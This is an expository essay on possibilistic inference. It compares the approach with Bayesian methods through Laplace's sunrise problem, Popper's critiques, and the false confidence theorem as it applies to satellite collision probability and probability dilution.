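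A second argument in the same paper leads to the same rule. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif define the information a contour carries about an alternative as minus the logarithm of that alternative's possibility, so a possibility of 1 carries none. The possibilistic rule is then the only one that neither loses nor creates information. A rule that leaves every possibility at 1 after the ten draws would lose information, since the draws are evidence against a share of 0.7. This argument assumes that possibilities from independent sources are multiplied. They acknowledge that taking the smaller value instead, as possibility theorists sometimes do, would lead to a different rule.

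The axioms are reasonable, and they make it hard to call dividing by the largest product an arbitrary way to normalise. But they assume that the result should be a contour, and none of them concerns prices, so they don't resolve the complaint about the two tickets. Someone who thinks upper probabilities must be coherent can accept all five axioms as rules for contours and still decline to bet according to the prediction formula.

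The axioms also don't determine w. With w = 2, a share of 0.5 has possibility 0.19 after the ten draws, and with w = 1/2 it has 0.66. When the likelihood comes from a real sampling model, as it does for the marbles, w = 1 is the natural choice. When the loss is only a convenient measure of fit, w has no natural value. The data can't be used to choose it either, because the usual method of picking the value that best reconciles prior and data always selects the smallest w allowed. In the paper's words, "one cannot learn how well one knows something". Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif recommend choosing w by calibration, checking how often the resulting regions contain the right answer.

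### A test in image classifiers

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, tested an approximate version of the rule in neural networks that classify images. They start from a constant contour over the network's parameters, take the relative likelihood as the updated contour, and give each possible prediction the highest possibility among the parameters that would produce it. Computing this exactly is infeasible, so they assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training image without affecting the others, and they train the network to output an approximate contour directly. They compared the method with twelve others that use a single network, averaging over five training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, it classified 92.0% of the test images correctly, and the best rival 91.9%.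 It scored 91.7 out of 100 at telling these images apart from unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, and the best rival scored 91.2. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was the most accurate at 70.9%, but two rivals were better at recognising the house numbers; the better of them scored 75.4, compared with 73.3 for the new method. On photographs of 200 bird species, its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 51.8% for the best rival. An ensemble of several ordinary networks was still more accurate on both CIFAR sets. These are good results for a method that takes about as much computation as ordinary training, but they are only indirect evidence for the updating rule. The training also includes a separate penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes, and without it the average score for recognising unfamiliar images in the bird experiment fell from 72.2 to 53.7.

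## The sunrise problem: inference from data without a prior distribution

Three red marbles in ten draws at least show that the bag contains both red marbles and others, but it is harder to know what to conclude when every observation has had the same result. Suppose an event has occurred on all n occasions when it could have. What is the chance that it will occur next time? The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked this about the sunrise. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) compare his answer with one that starts from complete ignorance about the chance.

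Laplace was responding to a problem that the philosopher David Hume had raised. Hume argued that logic cannot justify our expectation that the future will resemble the past, because we can imagine a change in the course of nature without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, since any argument from experience already assumes it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Let θ be the chance that the sun rises on any given day, and assume that this chance is the same every day and that the days are independent. The probability of n sunrises in n days is then θⁿ. Laplace gave θ a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Since the area under θⁿ is 1/(n + 1), the posterior density is (n + 1)θⁿ. The probability of another sunrise is the average of θ under this density:

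∫₀¹ θ × (n + 1)θⁿ dθ = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten sunrises, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 0.917, that the sun will rise the next day. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on another sunrise.

The Jeffreys prior for a chance gives (n + 1/2)/(n + 1) instead, or about 0.955 after ten sunrises. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors meant to express ignorance should lead to different answers from the same data. The maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable, needs no prior. But it is exactly 1 after any unbroken run, implying that the next sunrise is certain.

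Laplace's prior also makes it impossible to confirm that the sun will always rise. That claim means θ = 1, and a uniform prior gives any single value probability 0, which no amount of data can raise. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, describes Jeffreys's remedy of putting half the prior probability on θ = 1 and spreading the other half uniformly. Ten sunrises are certain if θ = 1 and have an average probability of 1/11 under the uniform half, so observing them raises the probability that θ = 1 from 1/2 to 11/12. Costa objects that the initial probability of 1/2 is arbitrary.

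Lee (2020) goes further in *Resolving the induction problem* and argues that we can have complete confidence in a general law without a prior. According to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020), one success is enough for this. Applied to a coin, the same formula would give complete confidence after a single head that the coin always lands heads, which is hard to accept.

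### Ranking the chances and calibrating the ranks

A possibilistic inferential model turns data into a contour for the unknown quantity without using a prior. The construction has two steps. The first ranks the values of θ by their relative likelihood R, which also served as the updated contour for the bag of marbles. The second replaces each rank by a probability:

π(θ) = the probability, if θ is the true value, of data whose relative likelihood at θ is no higher than that of the observed data.

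For each value of θ, the second step applies the probability-to-possibility transform to the distribution of possible data, as was done earlier for the manager's known distribution of costs. This step does not condition any prior, so inertia does not arise.

Two trials have three possible results. For each, the relative likelihood of θ is the probability of the result divided by its maximum over θ. The probability of two successes is θ², whose maximum is 1, so the relative likelihood is also θ². The probability of one success is 2θ(1 − θ), whose maximum is 1/2, so the relative likelihood is 4θ(1 − θ). For no successes, the probability and the relative likelihood are both (1 − θ)².

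If both trials succeed, the contour at θ = 0.5 is the total probability, under that value, of every outcome whose relative likelihood is no higher than that of the observed result. The relative likelihoods at θ = 0.5 are 0.25 for two successes, 1 for one and 0.25 for none. The sum therefore includes two successes and no successes, so the contour is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| Chance θ | R for two successes | R for one success | R for no successes | Results ranked no higher than two successes | Contour π(θ) |
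|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | Two | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | Two, none | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.09 | Two, none | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 | All three | 1 |

After two successes in two trials, the contour is θ² for θ below 0.5 and θ² + (1 − θ)² from 0.5 up to 0.8. At 0.8 it jumps to 1, because from there on the outcome of one success ranks no higher than the outcome of two, so all chances from 0.8 to 1 are fully possible. After ten successes in ten trials, the fully possible chances run from about 0.963 to 1.

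With the same ten successes, the hypothesis that the chance is between 0.7 and 0.9 has possibility 0.42. Its necessity is 0 because it excludes the fully possible chances. The hypothesis that the chance is above 1/2 has necessity 0.998, since no chance of 1/2 or less has possibility above 0.002.

### Validity and confidence sets

The second step guarantees that the true value rarely receives a low possibility. This property, called validity, says that for every θ and every α between 0 and 1,

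P(π(θ) ≤ α) ≤ α, if θ is the true value and the data are random.

To prove it, fix the true value θ and list the possible results by their relative likelihood at θ, lowest first. The contour value that a result gives to θ is the total probability of that result and all those ranked no higher. These totals never decrease along the list, so the results that give θ a possibility of at most α are all at the beginning. Take the last of them. Its total is the probability of getting any result in this group, and that total is at most α. If no result gives θ such a low possibility, the probability is 0. (For continuous data, the distribution function of the relative likelihood takes the place of the list.)

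The relative likelihood alone does not have this property. Two tosses of a fair coin give two heads or two tails half the time, and in either case the relative likelihood of θ = 0.5 is 0.25. A value of 0.25 or less therefore occurs with probability 0.5. The second step corrects this by replacing 0.25 with 0.5.

Validity makes the set of all θ with possibility above α a confidence set. The set leaves out the true value only if that value has possibility α or less, which happens with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, the set contains the true value at least 95% of the time over repeated experiments. It runs from about 0.22 to 1 after two successes in two trials, and from 0.733 to 1 after ten in ten.

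The guarantee holds for any sample size, but it does not make the result informative. The constant contour is also valid, since it never gives the true value a low possibility. Raner stresses that validity alone does not determine which procedure to use. For large samples, Martin cites a theorem that the contour built from the relative likelihood approaches a normal shape as narrow as standard theory allows. With few trials, this contour can be more cautious than necessary. If the true chance is 0.3 and there are two trials, the true value receives a possibility of 0.5 or less with probability only 0.09. Martin (2025), in *Reliable statistical inference using consonant belief functions*, lists problems with discrete data among the method's open questions.

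### An answer without a prior

Martin and colleagues get a single number for the next sunrise from the contour by choosing the estimate with the smallest upper expected squared error, which they calculate as a Choquet expectation. After two successes, that estimate is 0.75, with an upper expected squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.21 for an estimate of 1.

| Estimated chance after an unbroken run | Two successes | Ten successes |
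|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.75 | 0.917 |
| Martin and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.939 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.833 | 0.955 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 |

Martin and colleagues compare the first three methods for runs of up to 30 successes. Their estimate matches Laplace's at two successes and is higher otherwise, and it generally lies between his and the Jeffreys estimate. They acknowledge that the differences are small. They consider their estimate superior because it accounts for smaller chances that remain possible, and so stays below 1 without a prior. They add that it is the mean of a distribution in the credal set, so it can also serve as a probability for the next sunrise.

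This argument is weaker than it seems, because the estimate of 0.939 depends on the choice of squared error. The credal set contains distributions that give the next sunrise any probability from about 0.89 to 1, and minimising the upper expected absolute error instead would give about 0.962, which is above the Jeffreys estimate. A penalty for errors is easier to justify than a prior, because it can reflect the purpose of the estimate and requires no assumption about the sun. But the interval describes what the contour implies better than the estimate does.

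### Popper's objections to inductive probability

Martin and colleagues also defend their method philosophically, drawing on Karl Popper's criticisms of Bayesian induction. Popper held that scientists learn by proposing bold theories and trying to refute them, and that evidence never makes a theory probable in the way Bayesians suppose.

One of his criticisms concerns hypotheses that each entail the evidence, meaning that the evidence is certain if either is true. Bayes's rule divides both prior probabilities by the overall probability of the evidence, so their ratio cannot change, a result Popper called "shattering". Martin and colleagues adapt an example of Popper's in which all observations are made in Raleigh, North Carolina. One hypothesis says that all swans are white, and the other that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. If the second starts out twice as probable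 as the first, it stays twice as probable however many white swans people see in Raleigh.

Under the possibilistic method, a hypothesis about the unknown quantity that entails the evidence keeps possibility 1, so both hypotheses about swans remain fully possible. This seems to reflect the observations better than a ranking that comes entirely from the prior. But it does not choose between the two hypotheses, and a Bayesian can fairly say that no method should, since both predicted the observations equally well. The criticism therefore applies to prior rankings that have no basis, and a Bayesian with good reasons for a ranking can accept the result.

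Popper and David Miller made a more technical argument in 1983. They split a hypothesis h into two parts, "h or x" and "h or not x", where x is the evidence. The first part follows from x by logic alone, so they regarded the second as the part that goes beyond the evidence. If c is the probability of h given x, the probability of "h or not x" is 1 − P(x)(1 − c) before the evidence and c afterwards. It therefore falls by

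(1 − c)(1 − P(x)),

which is never negative. With Jeffreys's half on θ = 1, for example, ten sunrises raise the probability that the sun always rises from 0.5 to 0.917, but they lower the probability of "the sun always rises, or there are not ten sunrises" from 0.955 to 0.917. Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive. Several philosophers and statisticians disputed this, including I. J. Good and Richard Jeffrey.

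Martin and colleagues reply that, in their framework, the necessity of "h or not x" after observing x equals the necessity of h, which can be positive. For the hypothesis that the chance of a sunrise is above 1/2, it is 0.998 after ten sunrises in ten days. However, a necessity can be positive without having risen. If the chance is 1/2 or less, ten sunrises in ten days have a probability of at most 1/1024, so the lower probability of "the chance is above 1/2, or there are not ten sunrises" was already 0.999 before the first day. The same comparison shows no rise for any hypothesis, because the possibility of each value of the chance is at least as large as the probability of the observed data under that value. Martin and colleagues avoid the comparison by not assigning values to such mixed statements in advance. Their method therefore does not seem to escape the Popper–Miller argument, if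 one accepts that argument at all.

### Support that cannot be added up

The result about joining hypotheses is more convincing. After ten sunrises, Laplace's posterior gives a probability of 0.57 to the hypothesis that the chance of a sunrise is at most 0.95, even though every chance in that range makes the ten sunrises less probable than any chance above 0.95 does. The hypothesis is probable because the range is wide and many small probabilities add up.

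Under the possibilistic method, the same hypothesis has possibility 0.68 and necessity 0. Martin and colleagues prove that joining another hypothesis to h raises its necessity only if the addition includes the best explanations of the data that h left out. If we divided the chances up to 0.95 into a thousand narrow hypotheses and joined them one by one, the necessity would stay at 0, because the chances from 0.963 upwards explain the data better. This protects against false confidence, the tendency of probabilistic methods to give high probability to some false hypotheses.

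A Bayesian whose prior rests on real knowledge can reply that width matters if the prior implies that it does. Martin agrees that probabilities based on a genuine prior do not have this problem, so the objection concerns priors chosen because information is lacking.

The drawback of this protection is that the method never supports the exact law that the sun always rises. After any unbroken run, θ = 1 has possibility 1 and necessity 0, because slightly smaller chances are also fully possible. A single morning without a sunrise would lower the law's possibility to 0. Popper would probably have welcomed both results, since he thought that a law could survive tests or fail them but could not become probable. He also argued that science should not aim for high probability, because bold, precise theories have more content than vague ones and are therefore less likely to be true.

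### Data that nobody observed

Because the contour depends on the probabilities of results that did not occur, it can violate the likelihood principle, as in the earlier example of 12 coin tosses. Martin (2023) discusses this conflict for a series of trials like those in the sunrise problem in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media*. Suppose two trials both succeed. If the experimenter had planned two trials, a success chance of 0.5 has possibility 0.5. If the experimenter had planned to continue until the second success, the experiment could also have lasted three or more trials. The likelihood is still θ², but a chance of 0.5 now has possibility of about 0.285. Of this, 0.25 comes from the observed result and the rest from experiments of nine or more trials, which rank even lower.

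Jeffreys objected to this kind of reasoning because it can reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict results that never happened. The objection is especially awkward for the sunrise problem, since nobody planned how many mornings to observe. Martin and colleagues answer that we cannot judge reliably whether data conflict with a hypothesis without knowing what other data it would have produced. The coin example supports them, because half of all pairs of tosses of a fair coin give fairness a relative likelihood of only 0.25. But their answer persuades only those who want guaranteed error rates over repeated experiments, and it gives someone who cares only about the observed data no reason to give up the likelihood principle.

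To get both, Martin suggests calculating the contour under every plan that might have been used and keeping the largest value for each θ. With the two plans above, a chance of 0.5 keeps a possibility of 0.5. The new contour is valid under both plans, but its confidence sets can be larger.

A method that Martin takes from Walley is valid under every stopping plan. It divides the likelihood by its average under some prior, instead of by its maximum, and replaces any value above 1 with 1. If θ is the true value, the average likelihood divided by the likelihood at θ has an expected value of 1 under every plan. It can therefore reach 1/α with probability at most α, which is enough for validity. With a uniform prior and ten successes, the formula gives 11θ¹⁰, and the 95% confidence set runs from about 0.58 to 1. The set started at 0.733 when the plan was exactly ten trials. The choice of prior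 affects the size of the set but not its validity.

### The resemblance to a p-value

The contour value at a single θ is the p-value of a test of that θ, as Martin acknowledges, so a critic might say the method only renames an old one. Raner replies that the rules of possibility theory turn these p-values into assessments of every hypothesis at once, which remain reliable when a researcher changes the hypothesis after seeing the data.

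Suppose a researcher observes ten successes in ten trials and asks whether the chance of success, θ, is above 0.9. The opposite hypothesis has possibility 0.42, so the question remains open. She then asks whether θ is above 0.7. The opposite hypothesis has possibility 0.03, so she can accept the claim at the 5% level. With ordinary tests, choosing a second hypothesis after the first gave no answer could raise the error rate. Here it does not, because every true hypothesis includes the true value of θ and is therefore at least as possible as that value. *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference* (Kim and Zhai, 2026) emphasises that the researcher must keep the level fixed, and lets her withhold judgement when neither a hypothesis nor its opposite has a possibility at or below that level.

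Costa raises a deeper objection to methods like Lee's, and it applies here too. We can learn from a guaranteed error rate how often a rule succeeds over many uses, but not what to believe in a single case. Martin's reply relies on Cournot's principle, which is roughly that we may assume a very improbable event will not happen. If the chance of a sunrise were 1/2, the probability that the data would give that value a possibility of 0.002 or less would be at most 0.002. After ten sunrises, we must therefore either believe that something very improbable has happened or reject the value 1/2. This gives us a reason to reject particular values in a single case, but much less guidance about values with a middling possibility such as 0.4. A Bayesian posterior, by contrast, assigns a degree of belief to every hypothesis.

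### Ignorance about the chance, but not about the model

The method starts from complete ignorance about θ, but it assumes that every sunrise has the same chance and that the days are independent. These assumptions connect the future with the past, so the calculation does not answer Hume's problem of induction. As with the bag of marbles, the model excludes hidden mechanisms, such as one that makes the sun rise for exactly ten days. Bertrand Russell warned that expecting a pattern to continue can mislead, giving the example of domestic animals that expect food whenever they see the person who usually feeds them.

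Martin and colleagues accept this limit. They say their conclusions have meaning only within the model, which is surely not a correct description of reality, and they leave checking it to a separate investigation. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate rely on the same model, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them. But a valid contour can be badly wrong if the chance changes over time.

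Another consequence seems harder to defend. In a study of swans, the method gives possibility 0 to the hypothesis that all cats are black, because no value of the unknown quantity entails it. Martin and colleagues regard this as correct, since we learn nothing about cats by observing swans. But possibility 0 rules a hypothesis out, and someone who has learned nothing about cats should still give this one possibility 1. It would be better to assign no value to hypotheses outside the model.

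Laplace added that the odds of another sunrise would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons than for someone who only counted past sunrises. Martin's more general framework can use even partial prior knowledge, such as being 90% sure that a chance is at most 0.6, without requiring a full prior distribution.

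## Two satellites passing close: when a wider distribution gives more confidence

False confidence is a practical problem for satellite operators. When tracking data show that a satellite will pass close to another object, the operator computes the probability of a collision and considers moving the satellite if the probability is too high. Beyond a certain point, this probability falls as the data get worse, so very poor tracking can make a satellite look almost certainly safe. Engineers call this probability dilution.

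### Computing a collision probability

Tracking gives an estimated position for each object, with an error that operators treat as normally distributed. Most objects pass each other so fast that their relative path during the encounter is almost a straight line. Whether they collide then depends only on their relative position in the plane perpendicular to that path. They collide if their true relative position lies inside a disc in this plane whose radius R is the combined radius of the two objects.

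Operators centre a normal distribution on the estimated relative position and integrate it over the disc. Suppose the error has the same standard deviation S in both directions. (Real errors are often far larger in one direction than in the other, as Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*.) If R is small compared with S, the density barely changes across the disc, so the integral is close to the disc's area times the density at its centre:

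collision probability ≈ πR² × exp(−d²/2S²) / (2πS²) = (R²/2S²) × exp(−d²/2S²),

where d is the estimated miss distance. A larger error brings the exponential closer to 1, but it also spreads the distribution over a larger area, which reduces R²/2S². For a given d, the probability peaks when S is d/√2.

Suppose the combined radius R is 20 metres and the estimated miss distance is 100 metres, or 5R. The probability of a collision peaks at about 0.015, when the position error is 71 metres. The table gives exact values of the integral for four other errors, and the upper probability of a collision under a possibility contour for the same data.

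| Position error S | Collision probability | Upper probability of collision | Lower probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (20 m) | 0.000013 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 5R (100 m) | 0.012 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 20R (400 m) | 0.0012 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 200R (4 km) | 0.000012 | 0.9998 | 0 |

Excellent tracking and very poor tracking give almost the same collision probability. If the estimated miss distance is 100 metres and the error is 20 metres, a direct hit would require the estimate to be wrong by five standard deviations, so there is good evidence that the objects will miss. If the error is 4 kilometres, the same estimate is no evidence of a miss. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares the two situations to knowing that two cars are at opposite ends of a large car park and knowing only that both are somewhere in it. The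 cars are probably not side by side in either case, but in the second case better information could easily show that they are.

The low probability in the last row comes from a hidden prior. The operators' calculation gives the posterior distribution from a flat prior, as Martin (2019) points out in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*. Morris, Hejduk and Newman explain in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that this prior puts infinite weight on positions outside the disc, and so expresses "a prior certainty that no collision will occur". Precise data can outweigh this prior, but when the data are poor, the calculated probability of collision stays close to zero.

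The flat prior also exaggerates the distance between the objects. Random errors make the estimated squared distance exceed the true one by 2S² on average. The flat prior then spreads a distribution around the estimate, which adds another 2S². If the objects are heading for a direct hit and S is 20R, the posterior mean of the squared distance averages 1,600R², which corresponds to a miss of 40R.

### The contour for the same data

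A relative position at distance r from the estimate has a relative likelihood of exp(−r²/2S²). If the errors are normal with the same spread in both directions, this is also the probability that an estimate falls at least r from the true position. The relative likelihood is therefore already a valid contour, and the calibration step from the sunrise problem leaves it unchanged.

The nearest point of the disc is 4R from the estimate, so the upper probability of a collision is exp(−16R²/2S²), which gives the values in the table. The lower probability is 0 because the estimate lies outside the disc and has possibility 1.

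With an error of 20 metres, the upper probability of a collision is 0.0003, so the lower probability of a miss is 0.9997 and the operator has positive support for doing nothing. That support falls to 0.27 for an error of 100 metres, 0.02 for 400 metres and 0.0002 for 4 kilometres. As the error grows, the contour approaches the constant contour, which represents complete ignorance, while the collision probability approaches 0.

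An upper probability of 0.9998 means that the data provide almost no evidence against a collision, not that a collision is likely. The contour is also a poor guide to which encounters deserve attention first. Its upper probabilities for errors of 400 metres and 4 kilometres are nearly equal, although the collision probability is about 100 times as high in the first case. An operator who can move the satellite for only one of these encounters needs some information about how often such encounters end in a collision, and the contour does not provide it.

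### The false confidence theorem

In 2019 Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson proved that no choice of prior can remove this type of error completely. Their theorem covers every method that turns data Z into a probability distribution Q for an unknown quantity θ, as long as Q has a density. Martin restates it using a false confidence rate. For a hypothesis H and a level α, this is

FCR(α, H) is the supremum, over all θ for which H is false, of the probability that random data give Q(H) > 1 − α when θ is the true value.

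By the theorem, for every α and every τ between 0 and 1, there is a hypothesis H with FCR(α, H) > τ. So whatever probability below 1 we require before we are confident, and whatever frequency below 100% we choose, there is a false hypothesis to which the method will give at least that probability more often than that frequency.

The proof starts with a small disc around a fixed true value θ. Because Q has a density, the probability it gives the disc approaches 0 as the disc shrinks, whatever the data. If the disc is small enough, Q therefore gives it less than α with a sampling probability above τ. The hypothesis H that the true value lies outside the disc is false. But Q is additive, so the probabilities of H and the disc add up to 1, and Q gives H more than 1 − α whenever it gives the disc less than α.

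The last step fails for a possibility contour, because low belief in the disc no longer implies high belief in its complement. Since the disc contains the true value, a valid contour gives it a possibility below α with probability at most α. The necessity of H therefore exceeds 1 − α with probability at most α, however small the disc.

A critic could object that the theorem only concerns trivial hypotheses, which say that the truth lies outside some tiny region. Martin replies that a small hypothesis can be true and a large one false, so size should not affect how reliable a method is. For satellites, the tiny region represents a collision, the outcome that matters most. With a position error of 200R, no data can raise the collision probability above 1 in 80,000. The calculation therefore always gives a miss a probability above 0.99998, even if the satellites are about to collide.

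### How many collisions operators would miss

NASA's usual threshold for action is a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. According to Hejduk and Snow (2024) in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Balch, Martin and Ferson found that even if the true miss distance is 0, in many cases the computed probability would not reach this threshold.

The formula above shows how often this happens. If the objects are heading for a direct hit, exp(−d²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The collision probability is R²/2S² times this value, so it stays below a threshold T with probability

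2T × S²/R², or 1 if this is larger than 1.

With T = 0.0001, operators would miss 0.5% of direct hits when the error is 5R, 8% when it is 20R, and all of them when it is above about 71R.

Morris and colleagues applied Sweetser and others' general version of this formula to the tracking errors of three missions from 2021 to 2024. One day before the encounter, the threshold would detect an average of 71% of direct hits for the Terra satellite, 39% for the Fermi space telescope and 70% for the weather satellite NOAA 20. Adding up the computed probabilities instead suggests that manoeuvres would remove 91% of Terra's collision risk. These figures cover only objects large enough to track and assume the stated tracking errors are correct.

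Balch, Martin and Ferson recommended moving a satellite if its uncertainty ellipsoid meets the other satellite's. An uncertainty ellipsoid is a region around an estimated position that contains the true position with a known probability. In the simplified example, a circle of radius 3S around the estimated relative position replaces the two ellipsoids. It contains the true relative position with probability 1 − exp(−4.5), or 0.989. When the circle does not touch the collision disc, a collision can occur only if the true relative position lies outside the circle. The rule therefore misses at most 1.1% of impending collisions, whatever the size of the error.

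The drawback of this guarantee is that poor data always require action. In the example, the circle clears the disc only if the position error is less than 4R/3, about 27 metres. With an error of 4 kilometres, the estimated miss distance would have to exceed 12 kilometres.

### A confidence distribution for the distance

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the flat prior fails here but deny that operators need to give up probability distributions. They recommend a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior distribution for a single quantity but has a guaranteed error rate. Let C(δ) be the confidence that the miss distance is at most δ. Over repeated data, the value of C at the true distance must be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

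They obtain C from the sampling distribution of the estimated distance, without integrating a prior over the plane. The confidence that the distance is at most δ is the probability of getting an estimate larger than the one observed if the true distance were δ.

In the simulation, the combined radius is 2 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites just collide. As the tracking error grows, the flat-prior method assigns an increasing probability to a miss. The confidence distribution assigns a miss a confidence above 0.95 in only about 5% of the 100,000 simulated data sets. With an error of 2.5 and an estimated distance of 5, it assigns a collision a confidence of 0.22, compared with a flat-prior posterior probability of about 0.05. Its 90% interval for the distance runs from 0 to 8.63, while the flat-prior interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and narrowly excludes the true value.

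Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that the guarantee covers only one-sided claims, such as that the distance is at most 2. In their simulations, the true distance is 2, and confidence distributions tend to give high confidence to the false claim that it is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. For example, an estimated distance of 5 with an error of 4 gives this claim a confidence of 0.96, because little of the distribution falls between 1.5 and 2.5.

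Their remedy is to turn the confidence distribution into a contour:

π(δ) = 1 − |2C(δ) − 1|.

This equals 1 at the median of the confidence distribution and decreases on either side. In the example, the median lies between 1.5 and 2.5, so the false claim has a necessity of 0.

Yet Martin and colleagues concede that satellite operators care only about one-sided claims. An operator who knows the question in advance can choose a method that is reliable for it. The theorem shows only that troublesome hypotheses exist, and according to the reply, nobody has yet described exactly which ones they are. A new question may also require a new confidence distribution, and Martin and colleagues know of no general way to derive one using ordinary probability. Someone who wants to ask many questions of the same data therefore has more reason to use a contour than an operator who asks only whether two satellites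 will collide.

A confidence distribution can be hard to interpret even for the one question that operators ask. With an estimated distance of 5R and an error of 20R, it gives a collision a confidence of 0.97, almost all of it on a distance of exactly 0. Yet an estimate this close is equally rare whether the objects are going to collide or narrowly miss, so the data do not support a collision over a near miss. The contour from the reply's formula still gives a collision a lower probability of 0.94. The contour over the whole plane gives it a lower probability of 0, which describes the evidence better. Both contours keep their error rates over repeated data, so an operator cannot use that guarantee alone to decide which one to trust in a single case.

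### When the low probability may be right

A participant in *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that ordinary probability is enough for avoiding satellite collisions. The best argument for this view treats the flat prior as a description of traffic in orbit instead of an expression of ignorance. Suppose the true relative positions in many encounters are spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking errors. Then about one in 80,000 encounters with an error of 200R and an estimated distance of 5R will end in a collision, which matches the calculated probability.

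The one encounter that ended in a collision would have the same low collision probability as all the others, so operators would miss it. Moving every time would prevent it but take about 80,000 manoeuvres. The false confidence theorem and the Bayesian calculation are consistent because they concern different frequencies. The theorem is about how often a method errs when a collision is coming. The calculation gives how often a collision follows data like these, and someone who knows the true frequencies has good reason to use them.

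Whether the flat prior matches the true frequencies is less clear. Morris and colleagues tried to estimate a more realistic prior from the Hubble telescope's encounters, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own calculation. They also compared the total of the computed probabilities with the figure from a standard model of orbital debris. The two roughly agreed for the satellite NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2 the total was much higher. A prior that strongly favours misses should, if anything, have made it lower. Either the collision probabilities or the debris model must give the wrong collision rate.

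### Why operators do not always move

Every manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and risks a fault such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues therefore argue that an operator should assume a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision. They do not treat a low probability from poor data as proof of safety, and label such cases "No Conclusion" in their table of outcomes. That label fits an interval from 0 to 0.9998 well, but the operator still does not manoeuvre, just as if the satellite were known to be safe.

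The worst-case rule from the discussion of betting would lead to the opposite policy. If a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a manoeuvre, operators following the rule would move the satellite whenever the upper probability exceeds 0.001, which it does in every row of the table except the first. The contour does not favour either policy, so the choice depends on how cautious operators can be.

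NASA analysts Hejduk and Snow used encounter messages from October 2018 to December 2023 to estimate how often a more cautious rule would require action. Half a day before the encounter, the usual threshold would have required action about once per satellite per year for satellites 600 to 800 kilometres up. A rule that required action whenever a three-standard-deviation ellipse touched the collision disc would have done so about 75 times. At 350 to 500 kilometres, where the atmosphere makes orbits harder to predict, the usual threshold would have required action 8 times and the ellipse rule 248 times. According to Hejduk and colleagues, Balch accepted that his rule might not be workable in practice.

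Hejduk and colleagues also argue from debris too small to track, which they estimated in 2019 to account for about 95% of potential collisions. Operators already accept that risk, so the paper treats encounters with very uncertain data as a small addition to it. This argument is weaker than the one about costs, because being unable to avoid one risk does not make avoiding another less worthwhile. A more persuasive, related point is that very poor data make it hard to choose a manoeuvre and be sure it makes the satellite safer.

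A less demanding alternative is to replace a diluted probability with the highest value it could reach if the tracking error shrank while the estimated distance stayed the same. In the example with a 4-kilometre error, this raises the probability from 0.000012 to 0.015, well above the threshold. For twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018, Hejduk and colleagues counted cases in which poor data had diluted the probability. One day before the encounter, 33 of these cases required action under the ordinary probability, 75 under the maximum probability and 335 under an ellipse rule. New tracking can still push the probability above the maximum, since it usually changes the estimated distance as well.

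In practice, operators still rely mainly on the ordinary collision probability. Hejduk and Snow report that all the current handbooks recommend it, including those of NASA and the Space Safety Coalition. Under the August 2026 revision of NASA's handbook, operators should still plan a response when the probability exceeds a threshold. According to Satcat's *Pc dilution*, the conjunction service uses the maximum probability for diluted cases and suggests requesting more tracking. Better tracking reduces the ignorance, so waiting for new data is often worthwhile if there is still time to move the satellite afterwards.

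Another option is to manoeuvre when the contour's value at a direct hit, exp(−d²/2S²), reaches a threshold. This value is the p-value for a true miss distance of 0. A threshold of 0.0001 would detect 99.99% of direct hits, but Morris and colleagues cite a preliminary estimate that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. A threshold of 0.1 would detect 90% on every satellite, well above the averages for Terra, Fermi and NOAA 20, but it might still require many more manoeuvres. Elkantassi and colleagues compared a related p-value with the collision probability in about 75,000 real encounters, none of which ended in a collision. The collision probability reached 1 in 10,000 in 315 of them, while the p-value reached 0.1 in 5,246. Morris and colleagues think a known detection rate could justify many extra manoeuvres, especially for large constellations whose satellites steer themselves.
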